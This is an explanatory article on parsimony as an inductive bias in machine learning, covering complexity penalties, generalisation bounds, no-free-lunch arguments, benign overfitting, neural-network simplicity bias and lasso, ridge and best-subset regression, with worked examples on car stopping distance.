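# Parsimony as an inductive bias: when simple models are easier to read and generalise better

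## What does it mean to favour simple models during learning?

In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction, and a learner is an algorithm that finds such a rule from examples. Usually many rules fit the same examples about equally well. Parsimony is a preference for the simple ones, by some stated measure such as the number of terms, the length of the formula or how flexible the rule is. Philosophers call this preference Ockham's razor, after the medieval friar William of Ockham, and statisticians have long built it into their criteria for choosing between models. Its advocates in machine learning argue that people can read the resulting models and that these models predict better, especially in conditions the examples did not cover. There is evidence for and against both claims, and some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "simple".

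Suppose an engineer measures a car's stopping distance at speeds between 30 and 80 km/h and wants a formula for it. From physics, we know the formula has two terms. The distance travelled during the driver's reaction time is proportional to the speed, and the braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. A learner has only the table of measurements.

### Fitting, overfitting and two kinds of test

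The training error L(f) of a model f is the average size of its mistakes on the training examples. Training for accuracy alone picks the model with the lowest L(f).

Measurements of stopping distance are noisy because, for example, one car stops on a damp patch and another driver reacts slowly. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every measured point, fitting the noise as well, and then predict the next car's stopping distance badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* that when a model overfits, slight changes in the data lead to wildly different predictions.

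The usual safeguard is an in-range test. The engineer holds back some of the measurements, fits the model to the rest, and scores it on the ones she held back, which come from the same 30 to 80 km/h range. An out-of-range test checks the model's predictions beyond that range, such as the stopping distance at 130 km/h, where she has no data. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026), a paper on learning formulas, scores its results on both, with a second test set that lies strictly outside the region of the training data. It argues that a merely flexible model can do well on the first test but will typically fail the second.

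*Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) reports results for PySR, an open-source program that searches for formulas, on 389 noise-free tables in one variable. PySR recovered the underlying formula for 239 of them. Another 42 of its formulas matched inside the training range but failed beyond it, so an in-range test alone would have counted 281 successes, about one in seven of them false. The tolerance was strict (10⁻⁵), so a formula could fail by a small margin.

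### Why data never single out one model

Measurements alone cannot determine which model to choose. Suppose the engineer has measured at speeds v₁, v₂, … vₙ and has a model f that fits. Adding c × (v − v₁)(v − v₂)…(v − vₙ) to f doesn't change the training error for any value of c, because the added term is zero at every measured speed. At any other speed, the prediction can take any value, depending on c. The same argument applies after more measurements, with a longer product.

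The problem also arises outside that artificial construction. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the sine curve with the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π the two differ by about 1% at most, but at 3π the sine is back at zero and the polynomial is near 796. The researchers also trained two identical neural networks on the sine between −π and π. One took x as its input, and the other took the pair sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% inside that range, so a test there would not have distinguished them. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the network given x and 0.3% for the other.

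A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one model over another that fits the training data equally well. Every learner has one, because every learner returns some model. In the pair of networks, the bias came from the form of the input. Parsimony is another such bias, and like the others it isn't guaranteed to help. According to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), the no-free-lunch theorem implies that any learning algorithm will generalise better on some distributions and worse on others. A preference for simple models should help where the process behind the data is simple in the learner's sense, but can do harm otherwise.

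### Putting a price on complexity

Parsimonious training turns the preference into arithmetic. Instead of L(f), the learner minimises

L(f) + λC(f)

where C(f) measures complexity, for instance by counting terms, and λ (lambda) is a number that the modeller sets. The product λC(f) is the complexity penalty.

Suppose the engineer has two candidate models. Model A has 2 terms, the speed and its square, and a training error of 0.10. Model B adds seven higher powers of the speed, for a total of 9 terms, and has a training error of 0.08.

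| λ | Model A: 0.10 + 2λ | Model B: 0.08 + 9λ | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 | B |
| 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.089 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.170 | A |

The first row is accuracy-only training. The choice flips where the totals are equal, at λ = 0.02/7, or roughly 0.0029. Model B's seven extra terms reduce error by 0.02, or about 0.0029 per term, and λ is the smallest reduction that justifies including a term. *MurTree* (2020) interprets its penalty α the same way for decision trees (flowcharts of questions that end in a prediction), where a further question belongs in the tree only if it removes at least α misclassifications.

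In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write the general objective as average loss plus a constant, here called λ, times a penalty, and name two ways to choose the constant. One is cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn and keeps the value that gives the best predictions on the held-out parts. The other is the user's own view of how much accuracy simplicity is worth. Cross-validation favours simplicity only when it improves predictions within the range of the training data, since the held-out parts normally come from the same range as the rest. A user who sets λ by judgement may knowingly accept a worse fit for a model she can read. At λ = 0.01 the engineer takes model A although B fits her data better, so she is doing much more than breaking a tie between models that fit equally well.

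### What counts as simple

Counting terms is only one choice for C(f). People often call a model simple because it has few terms, a short formula or a linear form, and a model can easily have one of these properties without another. The formula (1 + v)¹⁰ is short, but it has eleven terms when multiplied out. A model that adds up weighted contributions from speed, load, slope, tyre age and thirty other inputs is linear and very long. The expression sin(40v) is a single short term whose graph is far from a straight line. Model A in the table is sparse, meaning that most of the possible terms have a coefficient of exactly zero, but it is not linear in the speed.

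Different methods favour different kinds of simplicity. In equation discovery, SINDy looks for an equation that uses few terms from a list the modeller writes in advance, while MDLformer penalises the length of the equation's description (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026, *From Observation to Insight*). Dubova and colleagues list a linear relation between inputs and predictions, and a restriction to a few key variables, as two separate judgements a modeller might make.

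They also sort the many measures of simplicity into two families. Parsimony by components counts the meaningful parts of a model, such as its variables, causes or mechanisms. Parsimony by constraints treats a model as more parsimonious the fewer distinct patterns of data it could fit. For example, a model on which an untested drug has no effect is tightly constrained, because it fits only one sort of result. A model on which the drug may have an effect of any size, good or bad, could fit any result.

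Models with fewer components are usually also more constrained, meaning that they can fit fewer patterns. Each new input in a regression is one more component, and because the learner can adjust its weight to the data, it also widens the set of patterns that the model can fit. The two kinds of simplicity diverge when the components are neither adjustable nor uncertain. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, which posits many theoretical components and makes extremely precise predictions. It is complex in its components but about as parsimonious as a theory can be in its constraints. Conversely, a nonlinear model with a single parameter has few components but can trace anything from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant.

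The claims that simple models generalise better and that they are easier to read rest on different kinds of simplicity. Dubova and colleagues note that discussions of predictive accuracy focus on constraints, while discussions of interpretability often focus on components. An experiment in which a tightly constrained model predicts well is therefore little evidence about whether anyone can read it.

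### Simple in which language?

Even with the measure fixed, the count depends on the vocabulary. In a language that includes sine, sin(x) is one function of one variable, but with only arithmetic it becomes the polynomial from the example above, which continues after x⁹/362880 with terms in x¹¹, x¹³ and so on without end.

This happens in practice. *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) describes a search for the formula behind the XY model, a physical model in which the energy of neighbouring spins depends on the cosine of the angle between them. When the researchers removed sine and cosine from the available operators, leaving only arithmetic, the search returned low-order polynomial terms that approximate a cosine, the simplest expressions it could still form.

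The familiar vocabulary is also not the only possible one. In *All elementary functions from a single operator*, Odrzywołek (2026) shows that the operation exp(x) − ln(y) and the number 1 can build every function on a scientific calculator. In that language, eˣ takes 3 symbols, x × y takes 17 and x + y takes 19, while the trigonometric functions need expressions too large to print. A learner that used this vocabulary and penalised length would reach an exponential long before a sum.

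If we call a model simple when its graph is a straight line, the judgement depends on the choice of axes. The relation y = x² is a curve on ordinary graph paper and a straight line on paper with logarithmic axes.

The usual candidate for a neutral measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. But that length depends on the programming language. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s, has the same problem because it gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts two idealised computers. On the "natural" one, a string of zeros is simpler than a string that starts with zeros and switches to ones. On the "gruesome" one, the reverse is true, so the two machines can support opposite predictions after the same run of zeros. Defenders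 reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate, whichever machine is chosen, but this is a long-run result that an engineer with forty measurements can't rely on. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that many see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

In practice, people write formulas in the standard notation of science. That notation includes a symbol for sine because so much in nature oscillates, so a short formula written in it already reflects some knowledge of the world. That knowledge may or may not suit the data at hand.

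### Hard limits, penalties and hidden biases

A modeller who has chosen a measure of complexity can impose it more or less strictly. The strictest way is to set a hard limit and minimise the error among models whose complexity stays below it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) writes the problem of finding an accurate model that people can interpret in this form. With a limit of five terms, the engineer gets model A however badly it fits. A penalty allows a more complex model to be chosen if its error is low enough. If model A's error were 0.50 instead of 0.10, then at λ = 0.01 its total would be 0.52 against 0.17 for model B, and the engineer would choose B despite its nine terms.

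Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that hard limits on which models can be learned are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because they may exclude a model that is needed to describe reality. He recommends a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, such as a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each weight that grows with the power it multiplies. If the data fall on a straight line, the penalty favours the straight-line fit, and higher powers come in only when they are needed to fit the data. On three small synthetic problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a 2nd-degree polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-degree one at every training set size.

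A model fitted with Wilson's penalty can still be hard to read. The penalty squares the weights, and with noisy data a squared penalty shrinks weights without making them exactly zero. The fitted curve may look like a line while the formula still has sixteen coefficients, so the model is parsimonious only by constraints. A penalty is also weaker than a hard limit. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) converts a set of hard interpretability constraints into weighted penalties, and acknowledges that these encourage the properties but do not guarantee them.

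The remaining kind of bias, which statisticians call implicit regularisation, comes from the fitting algorithm rather than the objective. Dubova and colleagues show polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 fitted to noisy data from a degree-3 curve. The degree-3 fit predicts well, but so does the degree-1,000 fit, even though it has far more parameters than data points and no penalty on any of them. This is probably because common fitting algorithms tend to find a smooth solution when many solutions match the data.

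Neural networks also have a bias towards simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) finds this tendency in the networks themselves, and the training algorithm may add biases of its own. The tendency can be adjusted, and it doesn't always help. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lets networks learn their own activation function, the small nonlinear function inside each unit, for particular datasets. Accuracy on new data improved in every domain tested, and the paper attributes the gains to more complex solutions. A network trained for accuracy alone may therefore already be a fairly simple function, so comparing it with a sparse formula means comparing two preferences for simplicity, one chosen by the modeller and one built into the network.

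## Why would a simpler model predict better?

The main argument for parsimony is that simple models are less prone to overfitting. Statisticians make this precise by splitting a model's expected error into parts.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the engineer repeats her whole study many times, each time taking fresh measurements at the same speeds and fitting the same kind of model. The noise differs from study to study, so the fitted curves differ too. Variance is the spread of those curves around their own average. Bias is the gap between that average and the true curve. When error means the squared miss, the expected error on a new measurement is exactly

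bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is the scatter of the measurements themselves, which no model can predict.

When a model is a weighted sum of terms fitted by ordinary least squares, every coefficient adds the same amount of variance. With n measurements and a noise variance of σ², the predictions of a model with p coefficients have a variance of σ²p/n, averaged over the measured speeds. If the engineer has 40 measurements that scatter by about 3 m, σ² is about 9 m², and each coefficient adds 9/40, or 0.225 m², to her expected squared error, even if its true value is zero. The table applies this to a driver who reacts in one second and a car that brakes at 7 m/s², with speeds spread evenly between 30 and 80 km/h. The figures are in m² and leave out the noise.

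| Model | Coefficients | Bias² | Variance, 40 measurements | Total, 40 measurements | Total, 400 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and speed (a straight line) | 2 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Speed and its square | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| First nine powers of speed | 9 | 0 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.20 |

With 40 measurements, the nine-power model predicts worst, even though it can represent the true formula. With 400, its error falls to 0.20 m², while the straight line's error barely changes, because more data reduce variance but not bias. The straight line and the correct formula each have two coefficients, so they are equally simple by that count and differ only in whether the form is right.

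The theory explains only part of this. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a philosopher's defence of complexity penalties, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that mathematics can bound the error from choosing badly within a set of models, but that whether the set contains a good model remains an informal judgement about the subject.

Wilson thinks even "trade-off" is a misnomer here, because his high-degree polynomial with the growing penalty can have low bias and low variance at once. In the table's terms, the penalty pushes the seven useless coefficients towards zero, where they add little variance. This works as long as the true higher coefficients are small.

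### A guarantee counted in bits

The engineer can't compute her model's bias without knowing the true curve. Another argument uses the training error and the length of the model when written down, both of which she can measure.

Each prediction counts as right or wrong. For instance, it is wrong if it misses the stopping distance by more than 5 m. The training error L(f) is the fraction of the n training examples that model f gets wrong, and the true error R(f) is the probability that f gets a new example wrong. The training examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the new example must come from the same distribution.

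Start with a single model, chosen before anyone looked at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that its training error flatters it by more than t:

P( R(f) > L(f) + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

A learner, though, picks its model from many candidates after seeing the data. A rule that guesses at random has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten yes-or-no examples right. Among 1,024 such rules, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, and a learner that minimises training error will then pick a rule with a perfect score.

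The remedy is to share out the risk of failure in advance. Write every candidate model in a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let K(f) be the number of bits that f takes. For any such code, the quantities 2^(−K(f)) add up to at most 1 over all models, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. So allow model f a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K(f)), and the failures of all models together have a probability of at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to f's allowance and solving for t gives the description-length bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model at once,

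R(f) ≤ L(f) + √( (K(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Wilson proves a slightly more general version, in which any weighting of the models that adds up to 1 can replace 2^(−K(f)).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error of a 20-bit model is at most 0.09 above its training error. For a 200-bit model, about the length of 25 typed characters, the margin is 0.27, and reducing it to 0.09 would take about 8,400 examples. Beyond about 2,900 bits the margin exceeds 1, which makes the guarantee useless because no error rate can be higher than 1.

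A learner that minimises the right-hand side of the bound gives up some fit for a shorter model, much as one using the penalty λC(f) does, except that the theory sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty per bit shrinks as n grows, so the learner can select longer models when it has more data. This rule is a case of structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s.

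### Any model can have the short code

The derivation never uses what the codewords stand for, so it does not prove that simple models are more likely to be right.

Suppose that, before collecting any data, the engineer decides to favour one ninth-degree polynomial with ugly coefficients. She gives it the one-bit codeword 0 and puts a 1 in front of every other model's codeword. With 1,000 examples, her polynomial has a margin of 0.043, the smallest of any model. The 20-bit models now take 21 bits, which raises their margin from 0.092 to 0.094. Every guarantee still holds. If the polynomial is bad, she will see a large training error, and she will have lost almost nothing by favouring it.

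Sterkenburg quotes the textbook conclusion of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The margin holds only if the engineer chooses the code before she sees the data. Otherwise she could draw a curve through all her measurements, then assign it the codeword 0 and claim a training error of zero with a margin of 0.043.

So the benefit comes from favouring a few models before seeing the data. The number has to be small because a code can describe at most 2^K models in K bits or fewer. Favouring short formulas in ordinary notation is one option, and a good one if such formulas are often nearly right, but the bound holds even if they aren't.

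The philosopher John Norton concludes from considerations like these that talk of simplicity is only a stand-in for specific background facts about the subject. Sterkenburg disagrees, arguing that a preference for simplicity is a strategy that can be sensible whether or not the truth is simple. A learner with a rich set of models has guarantees only if it divides the set into smaller ones and penalises models from the larger ones more heavily. A learner that just takes the best fit has no such guarantees. He admits that the mathematics does not quite rule out some other method that would do as well.

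This seems a sound argument for some penalty, but a much weaker one for any particular penalty, such as one on each term, because, as Sterkenburg also says, the theory cannot establish which way of dividing up the models is best.

Some guarantees about how well a model will generalise depend on the size of the set of models it was chosen from, whereas the description-length bound depends on the length of a single model. The size of the set is usually measured by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points to which the set can assign every possible combination of yes and no labels. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but never for four. Sine curves with an adjustable frequency can do it for any number of points, though each curve has a single parameter, so the number of parameters is an unreliable guide to VC dimension. A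 set of models supports such a guarantee if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and a smaller dimension gives a tighter guarantee, so parsimony here means constraining the set to keep its VC dimension small.

### Minimum description length and the Bayesian penalty

The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, also counts bits, but it counts the data as well. The best model is the one that gives the shortest complete message: the bits that state the model, plus the bits that state the data once the receiver knows the model. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same name for minimising the bound above, which is only loosely related.)

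For a regression with bell-shaped noise, describing n data points takes (n/2) × log₂(mean squared error) bits, plus a constant. Each fitted coefficient adds about ½ log₂ n bits, because n measurements can't determine it more precisely than that. Suppose model A has 2 terms and a mean squared training error of 0.10, and model B has 9 terms and an error of 0.08. With 40 measurements, B's better fit shortens the description of the data by about 6 bits, but its seven extra coefficients add about 19, so A gives the shorter total description. With 400 measurements and the same errors, the better fit removes 64 bits and the extra coefficients add 30, so B gives the shorter total.

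Bayesian inference leads to the same sum. If a model's prior probability is 2^(−K), the model with the shortest message is the one with the largest product of prior probability and probability of the data, so it is also the most probable model given the data.

Bayesian comparison also penalises flexibility without an explicit penalty. For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin is fair, and another that it could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. The flexible hypothesis contains the better fit to 6 heads in 10 tosses, since a bias of 0.6 gives that result a probability of 0.25 and a fair coin gives it 0.21. But the flexible hypothesis as a whole gives the same probability to all eleven possible counts of heads, so 6 heads gets only 0.09. The result is therefore more than twice as probable under the fair-coin hypothesis. With 9 heads, the probability is 0.01 for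 the fair coin and still 0.09 for the flexible hypothesis, so the result is nine times as probable under the flexible one.

The size of this penalty depends on the prior, as Wilson shows with a textbook example in which Bayesian comparison picks a polynomial of middling degree. He attributes the result to a bad prior, under which all coefficients are likely to be about equally large. With a prior that makes the coefficients of higher-order terms likely to be smaller, the same calculation could favour a polynomial of any degree, however high.

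### A bound for formulas

Symbolic regression searches over mathematical formulas for one that fits the data and is short. A formula has two sorts of freedom: its structure, meaning which operations it combines and in what order, and the numerical constants inside it. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, derive a bound that separates the two. With probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed formula has a true error of at most

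training error + C₁RG√(s/n) + C₂B√(ln N / n) + C₃√(ln(1/δ) / n)

Here s is the largest number of symbols a formula may have, and N is the number of structures within the limits on size and depth. R limits the size of the constants, B limits the size of the predictions, and G measures how far a prediction can move when the constants change. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers whose values are not given in the proof, so the result shows the form of the dependence on these quantities but provides no number to compare with a test score.

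N grows exponentially with s, so both of the main terms grow roughly as √(s/n). Formulas four times as long therefore need about four times as much data for the same margin. Limiting how deeply operations can be nested lowers the growth rate. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible tree shapes by up to 3.7 when the depth limit is 10, and by 2.6 when it is 3. A smaller vocabulary also lowers the growth rate. Removing sine, cosine and the exponential from a list of seven operations cuts it by a factor of 7/4, more than lowering the depth limit from 10 to 3 does, but this does harm if the true formula contains a sine.

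Because of G, a short formula does not necessarily generalise well. The expression exp(exp(cx)) has few symbols, but a slight change in c can change its value enormously. Nomura and colleagues connect this with a known problem in the field, that formulas with nested nonlinear functions tend to overfit. Their proof also requires an upper limit on the predictions, which a formula that divides by something close to zero would violate.

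### No free lunch

The most general objection to all this is based on counting. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. It maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and the task is to predict where it maps 0.

Most people would say 0, but the three observations alone don't favour that answer. About 288 quintillion functions agree with them, and exactly one in nineteen of these functions gives 0 for the input 0, the same share as for every other possible answer. A learner that considered all functions equally likely would therefore learn nothing from the observations about the value at 0. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem.

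A small set of models does not by itself explain why a simpler model would predict better. When all values are remainders after division by 19, the line f(x) = x fits the three observations, at x = 4, 8 and 11, and belongs to a family of 361 straight lines. The cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, but it predicts 9 at x = 0, where the line predicts 0. It belongs to a family of 361 cubics with the same x³ and x² terms. A bound that depends only on the size of the family is the same for both.

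The usual reply is that real problems are not an even sample of all possible functions. That must be right, or nobody would ever learn anything, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows which functions are more common in real problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to learning this from experience, with whole problems in place of single points, so a run of past problems leaves every possibility open for the next one.

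They propose a modified form of Solomonoff's theory that favours programs that are short given everything the learner already has access to. They prove that a rival learner can predict better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data. The ideal learner is not computable, and "simple" now means something like "easy to describe given what the learner already knows", which differs from one learner to the next.

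An engineer can fit a curve without first solving the problem of induction, because what she knows of the physics gives her reason to expect a two-term formula to predict well. But the theorems rule out any general justification for preferring short formulas regardless of subject.

### Two razors, and Webb's trees

Pedro Domingos (1999), in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery*, separated two claims that people often confuse. The first is that we should prefer the simpler of two models with the same true error, because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that we should prefer the simpler of two models with the same training error, because it will probably have the lower true error. Domingos accepted the first claim, which he took to be essentially a preference for models people can understand. He argued that the second is false as a universal principle and also works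 poorly as a rule of thumb.

In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), Geoffrey Webb tested whether simpler models predict better. He took decision trees from C4.5, a standard program of the time, and added branches in regions of the input space that held no training examples. The original trees' predictions in those regions depended largely on where their splits happened to fall. Webb's procedure chose new predictions by assuming that similar cases usually belong to the same class. The larger trees had the same training error as the originals, because the changes affected no training examples. Over a range of common learning tasks, they were on average more accurate on new data.

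This result is consistent with the description-length bound, which only sets an upper limit on error. The longer tree has a looser bound but can still have a low error. However, the experiment weakens the case for breaking ties between trees by counting their branches.

Webb's trees had more components, but a defender of the razor could fairly call them simpler in another sense, because they gave similar inputs the same answer more often. This fits the distinction between components and constraints. But the razor can't help us choose a tree if we decide which sense of "simple" applies only after seeing which tree predicted better.

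### Networks that fit the noise and still predict

Large neural networks are a harder case for the classical theory. Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the true labels in a standard set of photographs with random ones. Popular networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, so they are flexible enough to memorise random labels. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training set and predicted the labels of new photographs well. Switching off the usual complexity penalties made their predictions only slightly worse.

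Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that training does not restrict the networks to a small, simple subset of what they can represent. If it did, they would have had a large training error on random labels, but they had almost none. A bound on the gap between training error and true error that covers everything these networks can learn must therefore be too loose to be useful.

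Belkin and colleagues (2019) studied how error on new data changes as a model grows. At first the error followed the textbook curve, falling and then rising as the model began to overfit. It peaked at about the size at which the model could just fit every training example, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent, though Wilson traces it back at least to work from 1989.

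Linear models show the same pattern, and there the reason is fairly clear. When a model has as many coefficients as examples, usually only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, noise included, and those coefficients may be very large. When it has more coefficients than examples, infinitely many sets fit exactly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients if it starts from zero. The more coefficients there are, the smaller that sum can be.

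A model can fit noise without much harm by spreading the error over many irrelevant inputs. Suppose one training label is off by an amount e, and the model has d irrelevant inputs, each randomly +1 or −1. The smallest weights that absorb the error have size e/d, with signs that match the example. On a new example the irrelevant inputs have fresh random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving an error of about e/√d. The whole error carries over to the new prediction when there is one irrelevant input, but typically only about a hundredth of it does when there are 10,000. Researchers call this benign overfitting or benign interpolation, where interpolation means a perfect fit to the training data.

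The same dilution would ruin the signal if it, too, were spread thinly over thousands of inputs. Interpolation is harmless when a few strong inputs carry the signal and many weak ones absorb the noise. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) describes the fitted function as the sum of a simple part, which predicts, and a "spiky" part, which makes the function pass through the noisy points. It is less clear how often real networks are in this situation. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), most practical cases lie somewhere between harmless and harmful, much closer to harmless, and nobody at the time had a general account of when each occurs.

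These results count against parsimony measured by the number of parameters. Wilson argues that they are consistent with a preference for simple functions, and he reproduces benign interpolation with a 150th-degree polynomial and his growing penalty. The polynomial describes structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise exactly.

He also applies the bit-counting bound to networks. The bound would be too loose to be useful if K counted millions of weights written out in full, but a trained network often compresses to a much smaller file, and K can be the length of that file. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used this approach on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and guaranteed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6%. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

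### A preference nobody put in

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied why a trained network should be compressible at all, using a problem small enough to measure. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They set the network's weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function each setting produced. They scored each function's complexity, K, by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

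Untrained networks produced any given simple function far more often than any given complex one, with a probability that fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects nearly cancel, so an untrained network is about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another. If every function were equally likely, almost all the functions it produced would be complex.

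The researchers then weakened the preference by starting a certain type of network from more widely scattered weights. They trained both versions to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the version with the weaker preference predicted much worse. It still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was too little to offset the number of complex functions. As the target became more complex, the gap between the two versions narrowed and both did badly. A learner that picked at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

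Tests on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. When the researchers made the digit task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels, the advantage of the stronger preference for simplicity shrank.

This is better evidence than the usual observation that networks generalise and also look simple, because the experimenters changed the preference and saw the predictions change. Using only the untrained networks' preferences and the data, they also estimated roughly how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the estimates matched well. So the preference seems to come mostly from the network itself and much less from the details of training. The experiment was limited to classification, and the researchers could weaken the preference but not strengthen it much.

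Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that findings like these are a full explanation. They argue that in the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a set of models with good prediction. The newer accounts define simplicity as a property of a single model, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking such a property to good prediction, and the property itself depends on the language of description. The compression bounds come closest, but they are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, which depends on the data.

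They consider some ways to fill the gap. The boldest is to claim that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is to look at how people collect, sort and label data, since that may make simple patterns learnable. A more modest option is to explain success one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for images, which they think have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

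Wilson and his critics are partly answering different questions. Once someone has trained a network and measured its compressed size, the bound applies without further assumptions about how simple the world is. But the bound doesn't explain why a network that fits well and compresses exists. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues partly explain this by showing that networks are biased towards simple functions, which helps when the target is simple too. They don't explain why photographs should be simple in the sense that suits a network.

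### Guarantees for the same range only

Every guarantee in this section, including the bounds for formulas and for networks, assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Bias and variance are averages over that distribution, and the true error R(f) is a probability under it.

The engineer's data come from speeds between 30 and 80 km/h. One model is her two-term formula, encoded in 20 bits. Another is the same formula with an extra clause that sets the stopping distance to zero above 80 km/h, encoded in 50 bits. The two give identical predictions at every speed in her range, so they have the same training error and the same true error. With 1,000 measurements, the margin is 0.09 for the shorter model and 0.14 for the longer one. The bound is 0.05 tighter for the sensible formula, but it covers only speeds at which the two models agree, and it guarantees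 nothing about either model at 130 km/h.

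## How are sparse and additive models fitted?

The bounds on true error justify penalising complexity but don't determine which penalty to use, so the modeller has to choose one. Most sparse models are weighted sums. The modeller lists candidate terms, such as the inputs, their powers and their products, and the learner gives each term a weight. A term whose weight is exactly zero drops out of the formula.

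### Three ways to charge for a weight

Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared errors without a penalty. Best-subset selection, which dates from the 1960s, adds a fixed penalty λ for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. Ridge regression, from 1970, adds a penalty proportional to the square of each weight. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, adds one proportional to each weight's absolute value.

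The methods are easiest to compare when the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each input's column of data has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The error then splits into one term per weight. If least squares gives an input the weight b, choosing w instead adds ½(w − b)² to half the sum of squared errors. So each method solves a separate problem with one unknown for each weight.

- Best subset compares the charge λ with ½b², the loss of fit from dropping the input. It keeps b unchanged if b is larger than √(2λ) in size, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.
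- The lasso minimises ½(w − b)² + λ|w|. It moves b towards zero by λ and stops if it gets there.
- Ridge, with the penalty (λ/2)w², divides b by 1 + λ.

Take three inputs with least-squares weights of 3.0, 0.4 and −0.2, and set λ = 0.5.

| Method | What happens to each weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | nothing | (3.0, 0.4, −0.2) |
| Best subset | becomes 0 if its size is below 1 | (3.0, 0, 0) |
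| Lasso | moves 0.5 towards zero | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| Ridge | shrinks by a factor of 1.5 | (2.0, 0.27, −0.13) |

The lasso gives exact zeros because its penalty can rise by more than the error falls when a weight moves away from zero. Raising the second weight from zero to 0.01 lowers half the squared error by 0.00395 but raises the lasso penalty by 0.005, so the lasso keeps the weight at zero. The same change raises the ridge penalty by only 0.000025, so ridge moves the weight away from zero. Because a squared penalty barely rises near zero, ridge gives every input a nonzero weight unless its least-squares weight is zero.

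The lecture notes *Sparsity, the Lasso, and Friends* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2017) give the usual picture of the same fact. With two weights, a limit on the sum of their absolute values confines them to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. The best-fitting point within the diamond is often a corner, where one of the weights is zero. A limit on the sum of their squares gives a disc, which has no corners.

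The lasso sets some weights to zero, but it also shrinks the weights it keeps. In the example it reduces a weight of 3.0 to 2.5, although the data give no reason to think 3.0 is too large. Best subset does not shrink the weights it keeps, but it is much harder to compute. Choosing 8 inputs out of 100 by brute force means comparing about 186 billion subsets. The lasso problem is convex, so any procedure that keeps going downhill ends at the best solution, and a laptop solves a problem of that size in a fraction of a second.

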